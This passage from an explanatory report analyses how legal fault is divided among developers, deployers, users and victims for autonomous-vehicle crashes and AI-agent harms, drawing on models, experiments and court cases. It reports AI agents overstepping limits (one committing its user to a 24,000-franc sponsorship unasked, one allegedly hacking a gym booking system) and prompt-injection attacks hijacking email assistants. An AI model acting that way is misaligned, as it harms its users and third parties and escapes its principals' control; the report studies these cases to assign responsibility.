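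Talley extends the model to AVs by letting the developer choose what share of possible hazards the software can handle. The car avoids every accident within that share and does nothing useful outside it. Human care is therefore wasted on hazards the car can handle, but for the rest, people usually need to be more careful than they would be around a human driver, who could improvise. An efficient law might require less care from a pedestrian near an AV in some situations and more in others.

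Ordinary negligence can fail in this version. A developer whose software falls below the legal standard pays for injuries but not for the precautions people take against its cars, so it may find it cheaper to miss the standard deliberately. Talley would fix this by adding the cost of those precautions to the damages. In the example, the pedestrian spends $400 on care and has a 0.8% chance of an accident, so the addition would be $400 ÷ 0.008, or $50,000, making the award $150,000. American courts do not normally compensate people for having been careful, so this is unlikely to happen.

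In the model, it also matters what pedestrians know about the cars around them. If they can't tell which hazards an AV can handle, they can't reserve their care for the others, so the best design covers more hazards. If they can't tell an AV from an ordinary car, the efficient amount of care around human drivers changes too.

A car can be useful without being perfect. The Waymo in Santa Monica hit the girl, but only after slowing to under 6 mph.

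### A model of mixed traffic

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, built a game with three levels. A lawmaker sets standards of care for AVs and human drivers, a manufacturer chooses how good its sensors will be, and drivers then decide how careful to be. When two vehicles $i$ and $j$ crash, vehicle $i$ bears this share of the loss:

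$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i/c_i}{\sigma_i/c_i + \sigma_j/c_j}$$

Here $c$ is the care each party took and $\sigma$ is the standard the lawmaker set for that party. If the standards are equal, a driver who was half as careful as the AV bears two-thirds of the loss.

In the main simulation, drivers took less care around AVs than around each other. As AVs spread, the manufacturer improved its sensors and drivers relaxed further, until AVs made up about 70% of traffic. Crashes and total social cost fell anyway, because the AVs' extra care outweighed the drivers' reduced care.

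That result depends on the manufacturer's priorities. When Di and colleagues made the manufacturer give much more weight to sensor costs, crashes and social cost rose as AVs grew to about 40% of traffic. Separate lanes for AVs did not reliably help either. They led to more crashes than mixed traffic when AVs made up less than about 60% of traffic, because the manufacturer bought worse sensors if its cars never met human drivers.

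The liability rule made less difference. The best rule held human drivers to a higher standard than AVs while AVs were a minority, and to a lower standard afterwards. Compared with equal standards, it reduced social cost only slightly, and it slightly increased crashes while AVs were a minority.

The model assumes a single manufacturer, drivers who always recognize an AV, and AVs that can achieve a given level of care at lower cost than people can, so the fall in crashes follows partly from its assumptions. It also excludes one of the more worrying possibilities, that carelessness around AVs becomes a habit around other cars. Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to ensure the game had a solution, so percentages such as 40% and 70% are not forecasts.

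### What pedestrians do

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they know that a car will stop, they can cross whenever it has room to brake. Millard-Ball therefore predicted that AVs would be slow in dense cities. His full article appeared in print in 2018, when very few people had encountered a driverless car.

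Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, show how sure a pedestrian would need to be that a car will stop. If waiting is worth −1, crossing safely +1 and being hit −1,000, a rational pedestrian should step out only if the car is more than 99.8% likely to stop.

They also ran a virtual reality experiment in which 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy street and earned extra points for speed. The estimated chance that someone would step into a short gap in traffic was 73% when the next vehicle was an AV and 26% when it had a human driver. In a second comparison, limited to situations where participants could make the human driver stop, the difference disappeared (71% and 72%). People seem to have been responding to the risk of being hit, not to automation itself.

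The experiment is better evidence of what people would do if they were certain AVs would stop than of what they do now. The participants knew that the AVs would always yield, and nobody could get hurt.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a real vehicle with 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. The vehicle was programmed to sometimes keep going without slowing down, so that pedestrians could not count on going first. They still went first in 57% of the conflicts. Three emergency stops happened because people were deliberately testing the safety operator, and those people said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without one. But the vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters per second, much slower than walking pace, so the results are weak evidence about city traffic.

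Survey results differ on how people expect to behave around automated vehicles (AVs). *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes an Australian survey of 493 people who reported a stronger intention to cross in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians were more cautious around AVs in most of the situations described to them.

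### What drivers do

Drivers' behavior seems to depend on what they believe about AVs. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) found in a Dutch field test with 18 drivers that people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that looked like an AV but was driven by a person. The researchers had told participants how the AV would behave. *In the driver's mind* (2024) points out that studies that gave no such information found no significant difference. If that pattern is real, more drivers may exploit AVs as they learn how cautious the cars are.

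Protective design will not make everyone less careful. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an AV than of a human driver, but moderate and defensive drivers were not.

The largest set of observations from real roads comes from Waymo's own sensor data. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of a driver cutting in front of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of Waymos and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers. The difference was similar among vehicles traveling at similar speeds.

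This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the sample size suggests. Gaps under 5 meters, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the two vehicles were not getting closer at that moment. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymos also leave more space ahead of them, which may affect where people cut in. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the data with separate recordings from Phoenix and found that the data may record the AVs' movements inaccurately or come from older, more cautious software.

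Waymo's cars used to let everyone else go first but now drive more assertively, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Some people still take advantage of them. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes ahead of them out of turn at stop signs because she knows they will wait.

It is fairly plausible that some people take advantage of AVs' caution, but nobody has shown how common this is or whether it injures anyone. None of these studies followed the same people for months as they got used to driverless cars. Waymo's 93% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians suggests that any resulting harm to pedestrians has been small compared with the benefit, though the figure excludes delays and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo.

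### Deterring people without making cars more dangerous

One response is to make AVs less predictable. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could have a very small chance of not yielding, or could come uncomfortably close to people without touching them. A developer would find it very hard to defend in court a car programmed to occasionally risk hitting someone. The car also can't reliably distinguish a pedestrian who is exploiting it from one who hasn't seen it. It can be assertive much more safely by taking its proper turn at a stop sign.

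Fines can deter people without removing anyone's protection, because they apply whether or not anyone gets hurt and don't reduce a victim's compensation. In the pizza experiment, a police officer at the roadside cut the chance of crossing from 38% to 16%, even though the officer stopped people only half the time and they lost only points. A city can't put an officer on every corner, but AVs carry cameras that could record violations. If a pedestrian saves $1 worth of time by stepping in front of an AV, a $200 fine is enough to deter them as long as they expect to pay it more than once in 200 attempts.

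Video works better against drivers than pedestrians because cars have license plates. Identifying pedestrians would probably require face recognition, which is very intrusive for the sake of smoother traffic. Fining pedestrians may also be legally difficult. Since 2023, California police have been able to stop jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and a car that reliably stops arguably removes that danger.

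Some people block AVs for reasons unrelated to saving time. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a car and asked its passenger for her number. Nobody crashed, so a court would have no accident loss to divide. The video could still help the police, and the company could let a remote worker back the car away when the road behind is clear.

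### Attackers and the people who rely on safeguards

Moral hazard describes attackers poorly. A pedestrian may take more risks because a car has good brakes, but a thief has no reason to attack an AI assistant more often because it resists attacks well. Better protection makes the attack less profitable. Suppose a thief spends $500 to send hidden instructions to 10,000 email assistants and gains $10 from each successful attack. At the 2.09% success rate measured for the older Claude model in coding tests, the thief would hijack 209 assistants and make a profit of $1,590. At the newer model's 0.41%, the thief would hijack 41 and lose $90. The thief might switch to easier targets, and a spy who wants one particular file would not care about the average profit.

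Users and deployers might become less careful. An accountant who has never seen an assistant make a serious mistake may stop reading its confirmation requests, and a deployer with a safer model may connect it to more sensitive files. If successful attacks become one-fifth as frequent but each does ten times as much damage, expected losses double. Fault rules are more likely to prevent this than to change how pedestrians behave, because a deployer can ask its lawyers and insurers about liability before it grants the extra access.

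## How percentages of fault are set by rules, judges and jurors

A deployer estimating what an accident could cost has to guess what percentage of the fault a jury would assign to the deployer. American law gives jurors factors to consider when they choose that percentage, but no formula for calculating it.

### What the number compares

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, *Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, lists two factors for assigning shares of fault. One is the nature of each person's conduct, including how aware they were of the risk, how indifferent they were to it, and whether they meant to do harm. The other is the strength of the causal link between the conduct and the harm.

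Jurors would weigh conduct and causation in the case of the user who was watching a film when his car's driver assistance braked for no reason. For conduct, they would ask whether he knew he had to watch the road and whether the developer knew from its tests that the software sometimes braked for shadows. For causation, they would ask how much each failure contributed to the crash. The user's inattention is strongly linked to the crash if an attentive driver could have overridden the braking in time by pressing the accelerator, but weakly linked if the braking was over before anyone could react.

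Conduct counts toward a person's share of fault only if it helped cause the harm. If the user's driving license had expired a week earlier, he was breaking a rule, but that should add nothing to his share because renewing the license would not have made him watch the road.

Section 8 does not specify how much weight each factor deserves. Suppose a drunk driver hits an AV that has stopped for no reason, and neither mistake would have caused a crash without the other. Section 8 would allow a juror who cares mainly about conduct to give the driver 90% of the fault, and one who cares mainly about causation to give him 50%.

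According to the UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, Canadian courts set percentages of fault by comparing only how far each party departed from the standard of care. They don't consider the strength of the causal link. This removes one source of disagreement, but a very careless person who contributed little to an accident can end up with a large share of the fault.

Some places fix or limit the percentage for a common violation. In *Froom v. Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal set a 25% reduction in damages for victims whose injuries a seat belt would have prevented entirely, and 15% if the belt would have made the injuries considerably less severe. Michigan caps the reduction for not wearing a seat belt at 5%, and Wisconsin caps it at 15%.

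Fixed percentages make it easier to settle a claim without a trial. A legislature could set one for a violation that recurs with AI systems, such as switching off an assistant's confirmation requests. It is probably too early to do so, because confirmation requests vary greatly from one assistant to the next, whereas seat belts work much the same way in every car.

### Calculating the causal part

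Economists have proposed calculating each party's causal contribution with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It divides a total among several contributors by averaging what each one adds to it.

Suppose a driver's lapse alone would cause an expected harm of 40 (in thousands of dollars), a flaw in the car's software alone would cause 10, and the two together would cause 100. These figures are invented. What each failure adds depends on which one we count first:

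| Order of counting | Driver's lapse adds | Software flaw adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse first | 40 | 60 |
| Flaw first | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 65 | 35 |

In symbols, the driver's share is

$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(DS) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(D)$ is the harm from the driver's lapse alone, $v(S)$ the harm from the software flaw alone, and $v(DS)$ the harm from both. That gives 20 + 45, or 65.

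If neither failure does any harm alone, as with a speeding driver and an AV that stops for no reason, whichever one we count second adds the full 100. Each party's average over the two orders is therefore 50.

The method also works in cases where the but-for test fails. If either failure alone would have caused the full 100, removing one changes nothing, so neither is a but-for cause. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, by the economists Ferey and Dehez, applies the Shapley value to such cases. With two such causes, each party again gets 50.

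The calculation leaves out culpability. The driver in the table gets 65% whether he was drunk or had just been stung by a wasp. The result also depends on how many parties the court counts. If the speeding driver and the AV's maker are each necessary for the crash, they get 50% each. If the maker is two companies, a developer and a deployer, and the crash needed a mistake by both, each of the three parties gets a third, so the driver's share falls from 50% to 33% for the same conduct.

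A court can add culpability back as a weight. Dehez and Ferey (2024), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, treat a division as acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that weighted Shapley values produce exactly the acceptable divisions. In the example, the driver should pay at least the 40 his lapse alone would have caused, and the developer at least 10. How to split the remaining 50 is open to argument. If the court considers the driver four times as blameworthy as the developer, he pays 40 of it, for a total of 80, and the developer pays 20 in total.

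Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this matches the Restatement's procedure, which first separates injuries by cause and then divides whatever it cannot separate by responsibility. In the earlier figures for the Cruise crash, the hit-and-run driver alone would have caused $60,000 of harm, Cruise alone would have caused none, and together they caused $100,000. If the driver bears 25% of the extra $40,000 and Cruise bears 75%, the driver owes $70,000 in total and Cruise owes $30,000, the same amounts as before.

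The formula's inputs are hard to find in practice. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) describes a test environment for AI agents that handle money, in which researchers can run the same task with and without a fault in the systems that feed the agent information, and compare the losses. A real car crash happens only once, so the two sides' experts would have to simulate what each failure would have done alone, and they would probably choose different assumptions. To use the formula, they would at least have to state those assumptions, whereas a juror can pick a figure such as 65% without stating any.

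### Separating a user's part from a developer's

Claims about AI agents may come with better evidence than claims about car crashes, because an agent's log can show what the user asked for and each step the agent took. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log to classify the harmful step. They would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions. They would also ask whether the agent had asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect other people.

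One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organizers he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

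Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would shift towards the developer or deployer that let the agent make commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation request. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share responsibility. The same rule would apply to the Australian agent that allegedly hacked a gym's booking system, because hacking was an unauthorized way to reach its user's goal.

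The answer changes if the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao compares the agent to an employee who abandons the job to do something else, in which case the employer is not liable. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

When a person acts on an AI system's advice, the division of fault would depend on how the system presented the advice. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Under Yao's approach, the lawyers would bear most of the responsibility if the interface had labeled the citations as unverified, but the developer's share would grow if the interface had presented them as real cases it had looked up.

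The comparisons with contractors and employees are useful but incomplete. A victim can sue a human contractor who does damage, but not an AI agent, so Yao has to assign the contractor's liability to the developer. The law of contractors does not itself require this. The framework also indicates who should bear most of the loss but does not give a percentage.

Relying on logs raises a practical problem, because the company that might be liable usually controls them. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective logs against that company. That seems sensible, because otherwise a developer could reduce its share of fault by recording less.

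*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) tries to set shares more directly, by basing each party's share on how strongly its intentions shaped the harmful output. A deployer that removed a model's safeguards would take over some of the developer's liability, which seems right. But when a stranger's hidden instructions make an assistant send out a client's tax files, the stranger's intentions shape almost the whole result, so the careless companies' shares could become tiny, as the motel owner's did in *Santelli*.

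A more promising part of that proposal borrows from American law on cleaning up polluted sites. It would presume each company liable for its share unless the company proved otherwise. Companies generally know much more than victims about how they trained and deployed a model.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) suggests scoring each party's responsibility along several dimensions and combining the scores with weights. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and jurors applying section 8 already disagree about them.

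### Who can be given a share

Shares of fault must add up to 100%, so adding or removing one party changes the shares available to the others. The AI system itself never receives a share, but the Miami jury in *Benavides* could assign one to George McGee although he had settled, and Louisiana counts even unidentified people.

Yao points out that California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, does not specify how to divide responsibility between user and developer. The law also limits only what defendants can argue, so jurors may still privately blame the AI and then have to assign that blame to someone else.

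An employer who is liable for an employee's carelessness takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. No such rule automatically adds an AI system's share of the fault to its deployer's.

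The list of parties can affect people's judgments as well as the arithmetic. One experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts after a user told it to obtain money. Participants considered the AI less of a cause when the story separately described a developer that had skipped security evaluations. They rated the developer as about equally causal, even though the AI had carried out the theft.

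### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors apportion fault when they must exclude the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor gave an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which later leaked it.

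Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned some rules about compensation and divided the fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They were much more likely to do so in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm, which suggests that many were partly blaming the deployer. Some saw the AI as a careless actor in its own right, while others said it could only do what its deployer allowed.

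Three participants began with identical figures for the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who chose 10/55/35 moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. The one who chose 12/47/41 increased the three remaining shares in proportion. The one who chose 25/30/45 raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the deployer's.

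Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The looser measure counts any answer in which the deployer does not absorb the AI's share, apart from small differences. By this measure, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%), and 12/47/41 would count. The stricter measure counts only shifts beyond proportional scaling. By this measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and only 25/30/45 would count among the three splits in the table.

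The stricter measure is more convincing evidence that victims and users are getting blame they would otherwise have escaped. The looser one depends on the assumption that the deployer should absorb everything. The comparison with employees is one argument for that assumption, but a juror who raises everyone's share by the same proportion has not changed their mind about anybody. Even the 27% may be a little high, because no comparison group answered a second time with the AI still on the list. Some of the shifts may therefore have come from jurors simply reconsidering their answers.

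Although both jurors started from the same view of the facts, their percentages lead to different damages. On a $100,000 loss, with several liability and pure comparative negligence, the 10/55/35 division lets the victim claim $90,000 in total, of which the deployer owes $55,000. With 25/30/45, the victim can claim $75,000, of which the deployer owes $30,000.

Some participants did reason as AB 316's supporters might hope. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

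The experiment also tested how consistently people turn reasons into percentages. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, when their answers implied that one party was more responsible than another, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced 58%.

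However, when their answers made two parties look equally responsible, the shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. People seem to be fairly good at ranking the parties but much worse at judging how far apart they are. A lawyer can therefore predict who will get the largest share more confidently than how large it will be, even though the law uses the percentages to decide how much each party pays.

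### Whether jurors aim for a threshold

Rules with a threshold give jurors a reason to adjust their findings. A juror who thinks the victim was 50% at fault, and learns that the victim gets no compensation at 50%, may choose 49% instead. The Supreme Court of California suspected jurors of something similar when it abandoned contributory negligence in *Li*.

In the third phase of the experiment, about two-thirds of the participants learned one of four rules with fault thresholds. One rule barred victims from recovering if they were at all at fault, and another barred them if they were at least 50% at fault. The third made the deployer liable for the whole recoverable sum if it was at all at fault, and the fourth did so if it was at least 51% at fault. The remaining participants learned only rules without thresholds.

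Among people who had learned a threshold rule, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the line, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the other group. After adjustments, learning a threshold rule raised the proportion of results on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect for any of the four rules when they analyzed each one separately.

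The participants who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. A trial judge who saw only the percentages could not tell such a verdict from an honest change of mind.

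The test was weaker for some rules than for others. Testing whether contributory negligence tempts jurors to find a slightly careless victim blameless requires jurors who think the victim was slightly careless, and only 23% of the relevant answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault.

The effect may be larger among real juries. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim above 50% than juries in states with pure comparative negligence. Jurors may be protecting victims from the bar. But lawyers in those states also have reason to drop or settle cases in which the victim was mostly to blame, so fewer such cases would reach a jury.

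### Judges and a self-driving taxi

Judges divide fault when there is no jury, and they can order a new trial when a jury's division looks unreasonable. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 judges, mostly from American trial courts, at training conferences.

In the experiment on fault, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalker as she glanced at her phone. Some judges read that a flash of light from a mirrored building had made the road appear clear to a human driver, and others that it had made the road appear clear to a self-driving car's sensors. The two versions were otherwise the same. In both, the taxi company was being sued, and judges were told that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

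| | Human driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Average fault assigned to the taxi's side | 43% | 52% |
| Judges who assigned the taxi's side at least half | 51% | 67% |

The bottom row matters more than the nine-point difference in the average, because all the judges in this experiment came from states that bar victims who are more than 50% at fault from recovering damages. For about one judge in six, the type of driver determined whether the pedestrian received anything.

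Another 436 judges took part in an experiment on damages. This time the pedestrian was on a crosswalk, the company had accepted full liability, and the judges were asked only to value pain and suffering. Those who answered awarded an average of $330,000 when the car was self-driving and $256,000 when a person was driving. The median was $100,000 in both groups. The averages differed because more judges awarded nothing when the driver was human (13%, compared with 6% for the self-driving car), and somewhat more awarded at least $1 million when the car drove itself.

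Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias against AVs. That is reasonable for the damages result, because the injury was identical and fault was no longer in dispute. Some judges might still have imagined a harder impact from the AV, since human drivers often brake at the last moment.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also consider a more innocent explanation for the result on fault. A sudden flash can dazzle even a careful driver. A company that designs sensors can test them against mirrored buildings for months, and a mistake by its engineers would affect every car in the fleet. Under section 8, a judge could properly regard the company's mistake as worse conduct, even though the accident rates were similar.

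The share of fault that judges assigned to human drivers also varied in the versions where the driver had a name, averaging 39% for "Brad", 43% for "DeShawn" and 47% for "Bonnie". The differences between these averages were not statistically significant, but significantly more judges put at least half of the fault on Bonnie than on Brad.

### Crashes the AV did not cause

The public may hold an autonomous vehicle (AV) company liable even when somebody else plainly caused the crash. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people considered AV firms more liable for such accidents than either human drivers or the makers of human-driven cars, according to a summary on the website of PAVE, a group that promotes public education about AVs.

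The proposed explanation is that people notice the person in the AV was not in control, imagine that person taking over and avoiding the crash, and conclude that the technology got in the way. The pattern was more common among people who did not trust AVs.

This resembles the legal question of whether an AV could have avoided a crash that someone else started, except that a court should ask whether a careful driver would have avoided it, and people may mistakenly be imagining an unusually alert one. When a speeding car hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, there is usually nothing anyone inside could have done. The effect may also be weaker for an empty robotaxi, because it has no occupant whom people could imagine taking over.

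A judge can keep the clearest cases from a jury by dismissing them. A case like *Nilsson*, in which the car had begun a lane change and abandoned it, would be much harder to dismiss.

### When a person and a machine share the driving

Some experiments found the opposite tendency, with people blaming the machine less. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In every story in the main experiments, the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

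When the main driver was driving correctly and the backup swerved into a pedestrian, people blamed the backup, whether it was a person or a machine. When both should have acted and neither did, they blamed the person more than the machine. Which of them was the main driver made little difference, so the pattern cannot simply reflect who had the last chance to act.

The machine received less blame when a person shared control of the car. A fully automated car that failed to avoid the pedestrian received an average rating of 75.6. For the same failure, the machine's average rating was 59.5 when it drove with a human backup, an arrangement like Tesla's Autopilot, and 48.5 when it was the backup to a human driver.

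The gap between person and machine depended heavily on who was answering and how they learned about the crash. It was about 17 points in each of two experiments with people recruited online, about 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article, and only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of shared-control cars, and that federal safety rules might have to compensate. The last figure is weak evidence for that. Rescaled to total 100%, it is a split of roughly 51% for the person and 49% for the machine. The Miami jury gave McGee a much larger share, probably more because of the evidence of what he did than because of any general preference for machines.

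Studies of partly automated cars disagree about whom people blame for crashes. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) reports on a study in which people put most of the blame on drivers, even for crashes that the researchers thought those drivers could not reasonably have avoided. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes another study that found the reverse.

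### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because the researchers asked different questions. Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a human driver in one version of a crash with a machine in another, and each judge saw only one version. The British experiments on AVs that cross solid lines used the same design. Both found that people treated the machine more harshly. Awad and colleagues instead asked people to judge a person and a machine that had both failed in the same car.

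Both results could come from people expecting machines to be more careful than humans. That belief would make them more critical of a machine that hits a jaywalker. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest it would also make them more critical of a human who overrides the machine or fails to operate it properly. This belief does not easily explain why Awad's participants still blamed the person more when the machine was only the backup. Awad and colleagues suggest that people find a voluntary human act a more satisfying explanation than a mechanical failure, but they leave the question open.

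Blame also depends on the kind of mistake. Nobody could have predicted the flash of light in the taxi case. Rachlinski and Wistrich mention another experiment in which the driver had a chance to anticipate the hazard, and people blamed a human driver more than an AV. Participants may have assumed that humans are better at anticipating trouble. If so, a developer whose car hits a child near a school, as Waymo's did, might get more sympathy than it deserves.

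The experiments also offered people different parties to blame. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 people to rate the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. For fully autonomous cars, respondents put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A verdict form would rarely include the government, so jurors with the same opinions would have to assign its share of the blame to other parties, as Nguyen's participants had to do with the AI's share.

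Separate ratings are not percentages of fault. People who rate a driver and a machine at 70 each on a 0-to-100 scale have not said how they would divide a loss, or whether the pedestrian should bear any of it.

### What short written cases leave out

The judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* decided from about a page of text. At a trial, the taxi company's lawyers would have described the fleet's safety record, and an engineer would have explained whether better sensors could have worked in the glare. The pedestrian's lawyers might have found an email warning about mirrored buildings. Such evidence bears directly on section 8's factors and could easily outweigh a nine-point difference.

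Some of the findings may also be out of date. Awad and colleagues collected the data for their first three experiments in 2016 and 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the differences they found might fade as AVs become familiar. Jurors in Phoenix or San Francisco, who see Waymos every day, may already think differently from people who have only read about them.

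None of these experiments had participants deliberate. Discussion could expose a made-up assumption, like the one that raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51%, or it could strengthen a prejudice that most jurors share. Because real jurors deliberate, a survey average is also not a forecast of their verdict. If eight of twelve jurors would give a deployer 30% of the fault and the other four would give it 60%, the average is 40%. In California, where nine jurors must agree in a civil case, the eight need to persuade only one of the others, and the verdict could well be 30%.

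## Who pays when the rule-breaker cannot

A victim who wins a verdict still has to collect the money, and the person who broke the rule is often the hardest to collect from. Hit-and-run drivers and anonymous attackers usually pay nothing because nobody finds them. Even a user with insurance may not have enough to pay their share. Since 2025, California has required drivers to carry at least $30,000 of coverage for each person they injure. That minimum would not cover the $50,000 share of the driver in the first worked example, who was watching a film when his car braked for no reason.

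The rule for who covers a share that a defendant can't pay can matter more than how the jury divides fault. If that driver has no insurance or savings, joint and several liability still lets the victim collect $80,000 from the developer. To collect as much under several liability, the victim would have to persuade the jury to assign the developer 80% of the fault instead of 30%.

### Three ways to handle a missing share

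The jury in that example assigned 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the victim, 50% to the user and 30% to the developer. If the user cannot pay, a court can make the victim bear the user's $50,000 share, make the developer pay it, or divide it between them in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Who bears the user's $50,000 | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Victim | $30,000 |
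| Reallocation in proportion to fault | Victim $20,000, developer $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Developer | $80,000 |

Proportional reallocation gives the same result as ignoring the user and dividing the whole loss in a 20:30 ratio. A California appeals court reasoned this way in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, one of several such cases that Nguyen and colleagues cite. The court raised two solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%, "as though the insolvent or absent person had originally not participated". It rejected splitting the missing half equally, which would have produced 35% and 65%.

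This is a reasonable compromise when the victim and the company were both careless, but it can leave a careless victim with very little. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, the driver who sued was 20% at fault and a solvent defendant was 10% at fault, so the driver had to absorb two-thirds of an insolvent defendant's share. If that share were 70% of a $100,000 loss, the driver would recover about $33,000, compared with $10,000 under several liability and $80,000 under joint and several liability.

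Proportional reallocation lets a blameless victim recover in full, but it may burden small defendants heavily. In the earlier email example, a stranger's hidden instructions made an accountant's assistant send out a client's tax files. The attacker had 70% of the fault, the deployer 15%, the accountant 10% and the developer 5%. If nobody found the attacker and a court spread the 70% over the others in proportion to their fault, the deployer would pay $50,000, the accountant about $33,000 and the developer about $17,000. The accountant, who may work alone, would owe twice as much as the developer.

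Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon have statutes that reallocate uncollectable shares of damages in proportion to fault. But in Oregon, a defendant who was 25% or less at fault, or no more at fault than the claimant, pays only its own share.

None of these rules makes a defendant pay for a separate injury that someone else caused. In the invented figures for the Cruise crash, the hit-and-run driver alone caused $60,000 of harm, and the dragging added $40,000. If the police never found the driver, joint and several liability would let the pedestrian collect the full $40,000 from Cruise instead of only its $30,000 share, but she would still lose the $60,000.

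### Europe's rule for defective products

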